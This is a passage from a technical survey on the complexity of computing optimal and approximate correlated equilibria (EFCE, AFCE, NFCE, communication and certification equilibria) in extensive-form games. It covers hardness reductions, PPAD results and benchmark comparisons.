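She would rather leave, and every NFCCE has a total of only 2δ. Writing δ = 2⁻ⁿ takes about n digits, so the gap between the two cases can be exponentially large even when the tree is small.

This version of the argument also covers the other concepts. The equilibrium with a total of 2 is a pair of plans from which neither player can gain by deviating. In the other case, the first player can leave in a single move under every concept. So the best EFCE, EFCCE, AFCE and AFCCE are just as hard to approximate, which strengthens the limit of ⅞ from the game without the option to leave.

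The worst case may not be typical. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm, CFR-Jr, that approaches some NFCCE through repeated play, and in all their test games the players' total payoff was close to the best possible. The algorithm has to record which moves the players make together. For example, if two players alternate between both going left and both going right, each may do well in every round, but their average strategies show only that each goes left half the time.

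### The duty to obey after disobeying

The agent-form concepts are hard even where EFCE and its coarse versions are easy. Von Stengel and Forges showed that finding the best AFCE is NP-hard with two players and chance moves, and asked about the case without chance moves. Cheval and colleagues prove that the threshold problem is NP-complete in that case too, for both AFCE and AFCCE. Membership in NP follows from the same short proofs as for EFCE.

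The reduction again turns a formula into a game. An example is x ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), which has three clauses. One player, the spoiler, either ends the game at once or picks a clause and then a literal in it. The other player, the assigner, sees only the literal's variable and declares that variable true or false. If the spoiler ends the game or the literal is true, the spoiler gets −1 and the assigner gets 2. If the literal is false, both get 0. The total payoff is therefore at most 1.

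Without the last clause, the formula is x ∧ (¬x ∨ y), which is satisfied when both variables are true. The mediator tells the spoiler to end the game and the assigner to declare both variables true. It also recommends a literal at each clause, x at the first and y at the second, although play should never get there. The spoiler would like to reach a false literal, but if he picks the second clause instead of ending the game, he has used up his one deviation and must name y, which is true. He still gets −1, so the scheme is an AFCE with a total of 1.

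With all three clauses, no such scheme exists, because every assignment makes some clause false:

| x | y | False clause |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | ¬x ∨ ¬y |
| true | false | ¬x ∨ y |
| false | either | x |

Whatever lottery the mediator uses, at least one of the three clauses is false with probability ⅓ or more. The spoiler can decide at the root, before hearing anything, to pick that clause. Any literal he names from it is false whenever the clause is, so his expected payoff is at least −⅔. An AFCCE must give him at least as much, and since the total payoff is the negative of his own, it is at most ⅔. The same bound applies to every AFCE.

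The best total, then, is 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise at most the largest share of clauses that one assignment satisfies. Håstad showed that, for clauses with three literals, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those where this share is barely above ⅞. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above ⅞ of the best AFCE or AFCCE total, even with two players and no chance moves.

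Cheval and colleagues also show that deciding whether a game has a pure AFCE, one that always uses the same pair of plans, is NP-complete. In the game for an unsatisfiable formula, a single pair of plans cannot lead to (−1, 2), because the spoiler would pick a clause that the assignment makes false. It cannot lead to (0, 0) either, because the assigner would switch to the other declaration and get 2.

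The reduction does not work for EFCE, because the spoiler can then name any literal after picking a clause. In the game for x ∧ (¬x ∨ y), he can pick the second clause and name ¬x, which is false under the satisfying assignment. More generally, he can name x at the first clause or ¬x at the second, and one of them is false at least half the time. The best EFCE therefore has a total of ½. The total is also ½ for the unsatisfiable formula with three clauses, so we cannot tell from this value whether the formula is satisfiable.

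The difference also shows up in the linear program. A sequence records only moves that can occur together on one path, so the program for EFCE has no entry for "told to end the game, and told to name y at the second clause". It doesn't need one, since a spoiler who disobeys ignores later recommendations. For AFCE, those recommendations determine whether the spoiler gains by disobeying. A plan that ends the game still includes a recommendation at every clause, and all of them must fit the same assignment. At the second and third clauses, the recommended literal has to match the declaration for x or the one for y. The two clauses and the two variables thus form the same kind of loop as the four answers in the game with two private bits. Here the loop arises without chance, because the spoiler's possible deviations replace the random question.

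## Recommending a whole plan before play

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), each player receives a recommended plan for the whole game before the first move and may switch to any other plan. This is Aumann's original concept applied to the payoff table of the game tree, and an optimal NFCE is the hardest to compute.

A player who has read a whole plan can use every part of it to infer what the other players were told, which is why the mediator's password fails in the job application game. Recommending whole plans also increases the number of obedience conditions, because each possible recommendation has its own. A player who answers one of 30 yes-or-no questions can receive any of 60 recommendations in an EFCE, but any of 2³⁰ plans in an NFCE. The short list of probabilities that shows the threshold problem for EFCE is in NP therefore has no counterpart for NFCE.

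The linear program for payoff tables takes at most exponential time on the tree's full table, so the threshold problem for NFCE is in EXPTIME for any number of players, with or without chance moves.

### Two players and no chance moves

Finding the best EFCE takes polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves. Von Stengel and Forges proved that finding the best NFCE in the same games is NP-hard. Adding a guess to the game about formulas shows why the second problem is hard.

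As before, the first player names a literal in a clause, and the second player sees only the literal's variable and declares it true or false. Both get 1 if this makes the literal true. Now the first player also picks the clause, out of m clauses, and the second player guesses which one before seeing anything. If the guess is right, the first player loses m² and the second gains m².

The formula x ∧ ¬x has two clauses and no satisfying assignment. In an EFCE, the mediator can choose the clause and the guess by two separate coin tosses, and tell the second player what to declare only after he has guessed. The declaration always fits the literal, and the total payoff is 2. In an NFCE, the second player reads the declaration before he guesses. If it always fits the literal, it reveals the clause, and he guesses right every time. The first player then loses 4 in every round and would switch to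 the other clause.

The same reasoning covers every formula. Suppose an NFCE has a total of 2, so that the declaration always fits.

- The second player could change his guess and keep his declarations. Given his plan, his guess must therefore be at least as likely to be right as any other.
- The first player could switch to the clause that he is least likely to guess, given her plan. This would cost her at most 1 in the joint payoff, so his guess cannot be right with probability above 1/m + 1/m².

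These conditions mean that under at least one of his plans, no clause has a probability above 1/m + 1/m². This is less than 1/(m − 1), so every clause has a positive probability of being picked. The plan contains only one assignment, and the declarations always fit, so this assignment makes a literal true in every clause. Conversely, if some assignment satisfies the formula, the players can pick and guess clauses uniformly at random, and the total is 2. A fast algorithm for the best NFCE would thus solve satisfiability.

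### Forcing every assignment to appear

Cheval and colleagues prove that the threshold problem for NFCE is PSPACE-hard in games with many players and a chance move. Their warm-up proof concerns tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. Each formula is a list of terms joined by "or", and each term is a list of literals joined by "and". An assignment that makes a formula false is a short proof that it is not a tautology. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP, and deciding whether a formula is a tautology is among the hardest of them.

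The game has an assignment player, a formula player and one player for each variable. Chance picks one of several small games, called gadgets, with equal probability. In every gadget, the assignment player first sets one variable to true or false, knowing which variable but not which gadget. Another player then makes one move, and the game ends. Each leaf has an objective value of 0 or 1 in addition to the players' payoffs. The question is whether some NFCE has an average objective value of 1.

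- Compatibility gadget, one for each variable. The formula player names a term without knowing anything about the gadget. The value is 1 unless the term contains the opposite of the literal that the assignment player chose.
- Knowledge gadget, one for each player and each earlier variable. The player of variable i states the value of variable j, where j < i. The value is 1 if the statement is right.
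- Doubt gadget, one for each variable. The player of that variable either passes, for a value of 1, or bets on whether the variable is true or false. A right bet gives the player 1 and a wrong one costs 1, and the value is 0 either way.

All other payoffs are 0, so only the bets can tempt anyone to disobey.

To reach an average value of 1, an NFCE must pass the check in every gadget. The formula player names the same term everywhere, so the term must fit the whole assignment, which is possible only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Each variable's player must state the earlier variables correctly, so the mediator must include their values in that player's plan. The player must also never want to bet, so the next variable must be true with probability exactly ½ given the earlier values. Otherwise, the player would profit by betting on the more likely value.

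So each variable is a fair coin toss, independent of the earlier ones, and each of the 2ⁿ assignments to n variables has probability 2⁻ⁿ. An NFCE with a value of 1 exists exactly when every assignment satisfies the formula, meaning the formula is a tautology.

For example, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ ¬x₁ is false only if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. If the mediator avoids this assignment, the second variable's player knows that x₂ is true whenever the plan contains "x₁ is true", and she wins by betting on it.

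An EFCE avoids this. The player in the doubt gadget has not opened the recommendation for the knowledge gadget, because play reaches only one of them. The mediator can toss one fair coin and make both variables true or both false. Anyone who knows nothing else then believes each variable is true with probability 1/2, both assignments satisfy the formula, and the value is 1.

With 30 variables and 30 terms, the game tree has only 5,206 nodes, but any NFCE with a value of 1 mixes at least 1,073,741,824 combinations of plans. No lottery over polynomially many combinations has the same effect, so the argument that gives short proofs for EFCE cannot work for NFCE.

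### Quantifiers and the exponential bound

The PSPACE result uses formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that makes the formula true". Deciding whether such a statement holds is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Cheval and colleagues keep the same gadgets but give a player and a doubt gadget only to the "for every" variables. The mediator must still toss a fair coin for each of these variables but can set the others freely.

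The formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) is true when the two variables agree. The statement "for every x₁ there is an x₂" that makes it true holds. The mediator tosses a coin for x₁ and sets x₂ to match, and the player of x₁ cannot profit by deviating because no knowledge gadget reveals x₂ to her. The statement "there is an x₂ such that for every x₁" the formula is true is false. Here the player of x₁ has to know x₂, so x₁ must be a fair coin given x₂. The two variables then differ half the time, and when they differ neither term is true.

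The result depends on the chance move that picks the gadget and on a number of players that grows with the formula. An earlier version of the paper also claimed PSPACE-hardness for games without chance moves, using a generalisation of a gadget by von Stengel and Forges. Cheval and colleagues found that the generalisation was not strong enough and withdrew the claim. Without chance moves, finding the best NFCE is known to be NP-hard and in EXPTIME, and the same holds for two players.

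Florian Horn has since strengthened the lower bound for many-player games with chance moves from PSPACE to EXPTIME, as Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) report in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. The new bound matches the upper bound from writing out the payoff table, so the problem is EXPTIME-complete for these games.

Unlike the earlier lower bounds, this one does not depend on P ≠ NP. Computers can provably solve more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best NFCE in these games. The PSPACE proof left open whether polynomial memory is enough, and this result shows that it is not unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

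### The best Nash equilibrium is easier

Cheval and colleagues also showed that the threshold problem for the best Nash equilibrium in a game tree with chance moves and many players is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The same is true for payoff tables with three or more players. This question is called the existential theory of the reals, and the class of problems that reduce to it, written ∃ℝ, includes NP and lies within PSPACE.

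In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so one unknown per action is enough to describe their strategies. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities on its path, so each player's payoff is a polynomial in these unknowns. A player's best alternative payoff requires only extra variables and inequalities for each information set, like those in the program for EFCE that handle play after disobedience. The whole system therefore has polynomial size.

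This reverses the order known from payoff tables:

| Threshold problem with many players | Payoff table | Game tree with chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium (NFCE on trees) | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Nash equilibrium | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

Independent behaviour keeps its short description on a tree, while a lottery over combinations of plans can lose it.

### Finding some NFCE

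Finding any NFCE, good or bad, is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, because a player learns nothing about the others' plans from independent draws. A two-player tree always has a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities, and finding one is in PPAD, so finding an NFCE is also in PPAD. With three or more players, some games have only Nash equilibria with irrational probabilities. The best upper bound for these games used to be FixP, the class of problems that amount to finding exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations.

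The polynomial-time method for EFCE does not help with NFCE, because it searches over a set of weights, one for each way a player can disobey a recommendation. In an NFCE, a player can replace any of exponentially many plans with any other, so there are exponentially many weights.

In November 2026, Cheval and colleagues proved that finding an exact NFCE is in PPAD for any number of players, with or without chance moves. Their algorithm computes an approximate Nash equilibrium and turns it into an exact NFCE. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive their results.

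It starts with strategies from which no player can gain more than a tiny ε by deviating. Kousha Etessami had already shown in 2021 that finding such strategies is in PPAD for any number of players, even when ε has polynomially many digits.

The next step converts each player's strategy, which gives probabilities at each information set, into a lottery over a few whole plans. Suppose a player answers one of 30 yes-or-no questions and says yes to question q with probability p(q). She can instead draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and plan to say yes to every question with p(q) > u. This keeps the probability of a yes to each question the same. As u moves from 0 to 1, the plan changes at most 30 times, so she uses at most 31 plans. Her answers to different questions become correlated, but this has no effect because she answers only one. In general, player i needs at most dᵢ + 1 plans,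 where dᵢ is the number of actions at her information sets minus the number of those information sets.

If the players draw from these lotteries independently, the result is an approximate NFCE. A player's plan carries no information about the others' plans, so exchanging it for another gains at most ε on average. But there can be a very large number of combinations. If ten players each see the same question from a list of 30 and answer it simultaneously, each needs up to 31 plans, which together can form about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

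Most of the combinations are unnecessary. For each plan that player i might hear, dᵢ averages determine what she would gain by exchanging it for any other plan, including plans outside the lottery. Over all players this makes at most Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1) numbers. By Carathéodory's theorem, which also provides the short proofs for EFCE, a lottery over at most

K = 1 + Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1)

combinations has exactly the same averages. K is never more than 1 + N(N − 1), where N is the number of leaves. For the ten players, K is 9,301.

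The algorithm must find these combinations without listing the full product, so it adds the players one at a time. It extends every partial combination with each plan of the next player, then solves a linear program that keeps all the averages unchanged and gives positive probability to at most K of the extended combinations. It drops the rest before adding another player.

### From nearly right to exactly right

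The lottery at this point is short but still only approximate. The last step keeps its combinations and recomputes their probabilities with a linear program that minimises the largest gain from exchanging a plan. For any list of at most K combinations, the minimum of this program is either exactly 0 or at least

η = ((K + 1)·B)^−(K + 1),

where B is the product of the denominators of all payoffs and chance probabilities, after rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The reason is that the minimum is the solution of a system of linear equations with limited coefficients, and such a solution cannot be an arbitrarily small positive number. If the algorithm starts with ε = η/2, the list allows a gain below η, so it must allow a gain of 0. The program then returns probabilities for an exact NFCE.

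In the game where a guard and an intruder each pick one of two doors, dᵢ is 1 for both players, K is 5, B is 1 and η is 1/46,656. Suppose that in the approximate equilibrium the guard picks door A with probability 0.500001 and the intruder picks it with probability 0.499999. The product lottery uses all four pairs of doors, and the linear program replaces their slightly uneven probabilities with ¼ each.

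Larger games require extreme accuracy. With two players, one public question out of 30 and payoffs of 0 and 1, K is 1,861 and ε needs about 294,000 binary digits. The number of digits is polynomial in the size of the game, which is enough for membership in PPAD, but it is too large for the method to be used as it stands.

The theorem implies that finding some NFCE is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table. The problem is also very unlikely to be NP-hard, since an NP-hard problem in PPAD would imply NP = coNP. The theorem also guarantees that every game tree has an exact NFCE with a short description, even when the best NFCE has no short description.

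### Hardness when the list must be short

Membership in PPAD does not show that the problem is PPAD-hard. Cheval and colleagues prove hardness when the algorithm may only return a short list of combinations. For two players, finding an NFCE with at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) combinations is PPAD-complete. Such an NFCE always exists because the product of two Nash lotteries meets this limit.

The proof embeds in a game tree an r-by-r payoff table for which finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. A public coin toss decides whether the players play this table or a matching game. In the matching game, each player chooses one of m labels. The first player wins if the labels agree, and the second wins if they differ. The players choose their labels bit by bit, and play stops as soon as their bits differ, which keeps the tree small.

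In any NFCE, given either player's plan, each of the opponent's m possible labels must have probability 1/m. Otherwise the first player could aim for the most likely label or the second could avoid it. The lottery therefore needs at least m² combinations to cover the labels. If the limit is only slightly above m², almost no combinations are left for correlating the players' moves in the table. The players must then move almost independently there, and their individual move probabilities in the lottery form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the table.

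With r = 10, the construction uses m = 8,192 labels and a tree of 49,259 nodes. The labels need 67,108,864 combinations, and the limit is 67,256,401, only 0.22% more. Entropy calculations use this surplus to show that neither player can gain more than about 0.033 in the table, below the 1/r = 0.1 at which the problem is PPAD-hard.

These same games become easy when the limit is looser. One linear program finds a correlated equilibrium of the table, and the mediator can combine it with a uniformly random pair of labels drawn separately. This gives an NFCE with at most m²r² combinations, which is 100 times the minimum when r is 10 but still polynomial in the size of the tree. The hardness of these games therefore comes entirely from the limit. Cheval and colleagues also prove hardness for a limit of about 1/36 of the squared number of nodes, but not for larger polynomial limits. It is not known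 whether finding an NFCE without any limit on its size is PPAD-hard, or whether it can be done in polynomial time.

### Approximation through repeated play

There are polynomial-time methods for trees if small incentives to disobey are acceptable. Two 2024 papers, one by Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich and the other by Peng and Rubinstein, gave algorithms that minimise swap regret. A player's swap regret is the average amount she could have gained over past rounds by following a fixed rule for exchanging plans, such as "whenever I played plan 3, play plan 8 instead". If every player's swap regret is at most ε, the record of play is an approximate NFCE, in which no player can gain more than ε on average by disobeying.

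According to Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, the regret in these algorithms shrinks only as 1/log T after T rounds. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes a number of rounds that is exponential in 1/ε, although the running time is polynomial for any fixed ε. If the constant in the exponent were 1, an error of 0.1 would take about 22,000 rounds and an error of 0.01 about 10⁴³.

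Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in game trees, it can take any learner a number of rounds exponential in a power of d to reach an error of 1/poly(d), where d measures the size of the player's strategy space. The bound holds even for learners with unlimited computing power, and it does not rely on any unproved assumption. It also holds when the opponents' behaviour is fixed in advance.

The bound does not rule out algorithms that work without learning by playing, as the ellipsoid method does for EFCE. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute an NFCE of a game tree to within a constant error, and computing an exact one is in PPAD. The complexity is unknown for errors that shrink polynomially with the size of the game.

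### Games with other strategy spaces

The strongest hardness results for correlated equilibrium concern games in which a strategy is a point in a geometric region. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, relies on a generalisation of fixed points. A fixed point of a function f is a point that f maps to itself. A fixed set is a finite set of points in which each point is a weighted average of the values f takes on the set. For f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the only fixed point is ½, but {0, 1} is a fixed set because f swaps 0 and 1.

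A two-player imitation game connects fixed sets with correlated equilibrium. The first player picks a point x and wants it to be close to the second player's point y, while the second wants y to be close to f(x). In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x). In a correlated equilibrium, the first player obeys a recommendation x only if x is the average of the points y that the second might be playing, given that recommendation. Likewise, the second obeys y only if y is the average of the possible values of f(x). The recommended points x therefore form a fixed set.

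Approximate fixed sets are easy to find if they may have many points. Applying f 1,000 times from any starting point gives a set with an error of about 1/1,000. The hardness proof must therefore require high accuracy relative to the number of points allowed. It replaces f with a slower version that moves only a small fraction α of the way from x to f(x). For f(x) = 1 − x and α = 0.1, this is 0.8x + 0.1, which still has the fixed point ½ but no longer swaps 0 and 1.

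A cycle of few points under such a slow function stays within a small region, so f moves all its points by nearly the same amount. These movements cancel over the cycle, so each must be nearly zero, and every point of the cycle is close to a fixed point. For any single speed, some general fixed sets lack this property. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore run several copies of f at different speeds, which must all use the same averaging weights, and prove that at least one copy contains an approximate fixed point.

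It follows that for every polynomial limit on the number of combinations, there is a polynomially small error at which finding a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player games whose payoffs are quadratic in a player's own strategy. A further construction covers games with a constant number of players whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy and whose strategy sets are polytopes, regions bounded by finitely many linear inequalities. It approximates the quadratic terms with extra variables and inequalities. In these games, the problem is PPAD-hard for exponentially small errors, and also for polynomially small errors if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds.

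Game trees belong to this class, since a player's sequence probabilities form a polytope. But the inequalities for a tree only require that the probabilities of the actions at each information set add up to the probability of reaching it. The construction needs much more general inequalities, so the hardness result does not carry over to trees. Anagnostides and colleagues list the exact problem for extensive-form games as open.

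### The conjecture behind the polynomial case

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns generalised circuits, which are networks of simple arithmetic and comparison gates that may contain loops. The task is to give every node a value between 0 and 1 that is consistent with the gates. The conjecture states that this task remains PPAD-hard when each gate may be off by some constant and a constant fraction of the gates may fail altogether. It is named after the PCP theorem for NP, which implies that satisfying even most of a formula's clauses is hard.

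OpenAI has announced a proof of the version of the conjecture that the polytope result uses. With it, hardness for polynomially small errors no longer depends on an assumption. Anagnostides and colleagues still state their theorem conditionally. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) also states its result conditionally, and uses the conjecture for a different problem, pricing goods in a market without money.

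Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) prove in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the task takes polynomial time if each gate may be off by ⅙ or more, or if, at any constant tolerance, more than a fifth of the gates may fail. The conjecture can therefore hold only for constants below these values, unless PPAD equals P.

### Markov games with few players

Markov games are stochastic games that last a fixed number of steps, and at each step all players see the current state and then move simultaneously. Cheval and colleagues report that an approximate NFCE of such a game can be found in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed.

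Even here, the mediator has to coordinate its recommendations across states. A player who knows the whole plan knows in advance how well its recommended move will do in a later state, and can steer towards or away from that state. In the game with one bridge, the first driver does this when she reads "wait" and cancels the trip.

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-hard, even with only two steps of play, if the mediator has to draw its recommendations for different states independently. This holds for games with many players who each have two actions in every state. It also holds with only three players and a constant number of states if the allowed error is exponentially small. The proof shows that, with independent draws, each player's expected payoff must be the same whichever move the mediator recommends, and that equilibria with this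 property are hard to find.

A Markov game can be exponentially smaller than its explicit game tree, because different histories can lead to the same state. In a Markov game, the only thing hidden from a player is what the others are currently choosing. A tree in which only simultaneous moves are hidden is a Markov game whose states are its histories, so the efficient method also applies to such trees. It does not cover trees in which a player sees a private chance move, or in which a move stays hidden for longer than one step.

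## Mediators that receive reports and senders who know the state

The mediators described so far only send messages. If the players can also tell the mediator what they have seen, an optimal equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, even with private chance moves and any number of players. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) proves this for communication equilibria and, under one condition, for certification equilibria.

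In a communication equilibrium, a concept due to Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges, a player who reaches an information set sends the mediator a private message, receives a reply, and then moves. The reply can depend on every message any player has sent so far, so the mediator can pass information from one player to another. Players can lie or stay silent. Everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these messages added. For games with one simultaneous move, *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) uses a version in which all players report before the mediator recommends anything. A game tree can reproduce this version with extra nodes where players report but have only one move.

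In the game with two private bits, the players win at most ¾ of the time under any EFCE. A mediator that receives reports can make them win every time. It always tells the first player to answer 0, and it tells the second player to answer 1 if both players reported a 1, and 0 otherwise. Both players get the same payoff, so neither has a reason to lie.

Reports also remove the difficulty from the game in which chance picks a clause, one player names a literal and the other declares its variable true or false. The first player reports the clause, and the mediator recommends a literal from it. When the second player reports the variable, the mediator recommends the value that makes that literal true. The players always win, even if the formula is unsatisfiable, because the mediator can set the same variable to true for one clause and false for another.

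### When players lie

In the job application game, reports make both players worse off. A weak applicant can report being strong, follow the mediator's instructions for strong applicants and be accepted as often as they are. A strong applicant can likewise pose as weak, so both types must have the same chance of acceptance in any communication equilibrium. The company therefore always rejects, as it does in every NFCE. The payoffs are (0, 6), compared with (3.5, 6.5) under the password scheme.

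*The power of mediators* (2025) gives an example where the need for honest reports limits two players' total payoff. The first player's private type determines which of the second player's two moves gives the higher total. The first player prefers the same move whatever the type, and would report whichever type makes the mediator more likely to recommend it. The mediator must therefore recommend that move equally often after both reports. The best communication equilibrium achieves only about ⅘ of the highest possible total.

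Certification equilibria, which Forges and Frédéric Koessler introduced, limit the lies that players can tell. At each information set I, a player can send only the messages in a set S(I). For example, only a graduate can show a diploma. A player can always report the truth or stay silent, and in a full-certification equilibrium these are the only options.

With full certification, the mediator in the job application game can tell the company to accept strong applicants and reject everyone else, including those who stay silent. The payoffs are then (2, 8). The total is 10, as in the password scheme, but the company gets more.

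The polynomial-time result for certification equilibria requires the nested range condition, due to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. Under this condition, if a player at I′ can claim to be at I, the player can also send every other message available at I. The condition holds when players can say anything and under full certification.

The following example violates the condition and shows why it is needed. Suppose a weak applicant can pass for average and an average one can pass for strong, but a weak one cannot pass for strong. A mediator that wants to accept everyone but the weak can do so by accepting only applicants who claim to be strong, since average applicants will falsely make that claim and weak ones cannot. Honest reporting cannot produce this outcome, because the mediator would have to accept anyone who claimed to be average, including weak applicants. Without the condition,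 Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm still runs, but it finds only the best equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly.

### The algorithm

The algorithm adds the mediator to the game as an extra player. A naive version of this game would be far too large, because players can send any sequence of messages and the mediator can answer each in many ways. The algorithm keeps the game small with three simplifications.

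By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider equilibria in which players report their true information sets and follow the mediator's recommendations. Given any other equilibrium, a new mediator can ask each player for the truth, work out what that player would have told the original mediator, and translate the original reply into a recommended move. A player who could gain by lying to the new mediator could also have gained by sending the corresponding messages to the original one. The nested range condition ensures that those messages were available.

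Second, an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time. The enlarged game therefore never has two players deviating.

Third, the mediator can treat an impossible report as silence. If it told a player to go left and the next report describes an information set that comes after going right, the player has lied or disobeyed. The mediator then stops advising that player, but it can still punish the player through its advice to the others. The reports it accepts from a deviating player always form a sequence of the original tree.

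A position in the enlarged game consists of a node of the original tree, the sequence that the deviating player has reported, if anyone has deviated, and a marker for whose turn it is to report, recommend or move. With |H| nodes and |Σ| sequences across all players, the enlarged game has on the order of |H|·|Σ| positions.

Let μ be the mediator's strategy, written as probabilities of sequences, and let d be honest and obedient play. The algorithm solves

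maximise u₀(μ, d)
subject to u_i(μ, x, d) ≤ u_i(μ, d) for every player i and every strategy x of that player,

where u₀ is the objective, such as the total payoff, and u_i(μ, x, d) is player i's payoff when i plays x and the others play d. Since d is fixed, everything is linear in μ. There are exponentially many strategies x, but extra variables for play after a deviation replace them, as in the program for EFCE. The result is a single linear program whose size is of order n·|H|·|Σ| for n players.

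Suppose two players each see one of 30 yes-or-no questions and answer without seeing the other's question or answer. The tree has 6,301 nodes and the players have 122 sequences in total, so n·|H|·|Σ| is about 1.5 million.

Full certification makes the program much smaller. A deviating player cannot invent a history, so the algorithm only has to record which recommendation on the actual path the player ignored. The number of positions is at most the product of the number of nodes, the depth of the tree, and the largest number of branches at a node.

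### Why an EFCE is harder to optimise

The same construction gives exactly an EFCE under full certification if the mediator remembers only its exchanges with the player it is now advising. In the two-bit game, the mediator must then choose an answer for the second player's bit without knowing the first player's bit or its own earlier advice.

Such a mediator acts like a player without perfect recall. Kuhn's theorem no longer applies, so probabilities chosen separately at each decision point cannot reproduce every lottery over plans. In the two-bit game, the mediator has only four decision points, one for each value of each player's bit, but must randomise over 16 plans to use all its options. A mediator that remembers everything has ten decision points, two for the first player and eight for the second. The eight correspond to the combinations of the first player's report, the advice given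 to the first player and the second player's report. Ten probabilities, one at each point, are enough to describe any behaviour, and the linear program optimises over them directly.

Zhang and Sandholm conclude that the mediator's imperfect recall causes the hardness within this family of concepts. The explanation does not cover NFCE, where the mediator reveals whole plans at once and so does not fit the construction. In some games, such as two-player games without chance moves, an optimal EFCE is easy to compute despite the mediator's imperfect recall.

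### Comparing the concepts

| Concept | What the mediator can use when it advises a player | Ways to deviate |
|---|---|---|
| EFCE | that player's information set and its earlier advice to that player | disobey |
| Communication equilibrium | all reports and advice so far | lie, stay silent, disobey |
| Full-certification equilibrium | all reports and advice so far | stay silent, disobey |

An EFCE requires a way to deliver each recommendation only at the right information set. A communication equilibrium needs only private channels and a mediator with memory, and a certification equilibrium also needs evidence that the mediator can check.

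Zhang and Sandholm argue that many proposed uses of correlated equilibrium fit the other two concepts better. For example, a ride-sharing company remembers what it learns from one driver when it advises another. The argument is weaker when the mediator must keep information separate, for instance for legal reasons, or cannot receive messages.

*Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) shows that when five or more players have private information and move once, simultaneously, they can reproduce any communication equilibrium without a mediator by talking among themselves for finitely many rounds.

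Every NFCE outcome is also a communication equilibrium outcome, because the mediator can send each player a whole plan and ignore all reports. Every communication equilibrium is a full-certification equilibrium, because preventing players from lying only removes deviations. Every EFCE is also a full-certification equilibrium, because a mediator with full memory can act as if it had forgotten. Neither EFCE nor communication equilibrium contains the other. The winning scheme for the two-bit game is a communication equilibrium but not an EFCE, and the password scheme is an EFCE but not a communication equilibrium.

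In older papers, "extensive-form correlated equilibrium" can mean a different concept, which Forges gave that name in 1986. Its mediator sends advice in stages but receives no reports. *Information design in multi-stage games* places this concept within communication equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm call it autonomous correlated equilibrium and note that it is NP-hard to optimise.

The linear-deviation correlated equilibria that Farina and Pipis's algorithm finds can also be explained by lying to a mediator. *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (2023) proves that linear deviations are exactly those available to a player who can ask a mediator for recommendations at any time, regardless of the game's timing. An EFCE rules out fewer deviations, because its players hear only the advice for the information sets they reach.

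Zhang and Sandholm compared the concepts on benchmark games, using four processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The table shows the best total payoff and the time to compute it. The EFCE results come from the earlier experiments with the correlation DAG and column generation.

| Game | Leaves | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, three rounds of bargaining | 5,632 | 15.00; 2.46 s | 15.00; 1.78 s | 0.82; 17 min 7 s |
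| Ride-sharing, first map, three steps | 4,356 | 9.37; 12 min 31 s | 9.62; 0.16 s | 9.59; 3 min 9 s |
| Ride-sharing, second map, three steps | 4,096 | 10.79; 6 min 35 s | 11.49; 0.19 s | 11.46; 7 min 43 s |
| Ride-sharing, first map, four steps | 229,888 | out of memory | 10.50; 2.34 s | out of memory |

In the ride-sharing games, the mediator raises the total payoff by passing information between drivers. In Sheriff, the smuggler can lie about the cargo, and all communication equilibria give the same payoffs, which are the worst that any EFCE gives. The polynomial-time problem is often the slowest to solve in practice, because its linear program grows roughly with the square of the size of the game tree.

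Payments can offset the losses caused by lying. If the mediator always learns whether a player was honest, and can pay as much as the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, it can enforce any behaviour. In the smallest version of Sheriff, payments raised the highest total payoff in a communication equilibrium from 0.82 to 42, after subtracting the payments.

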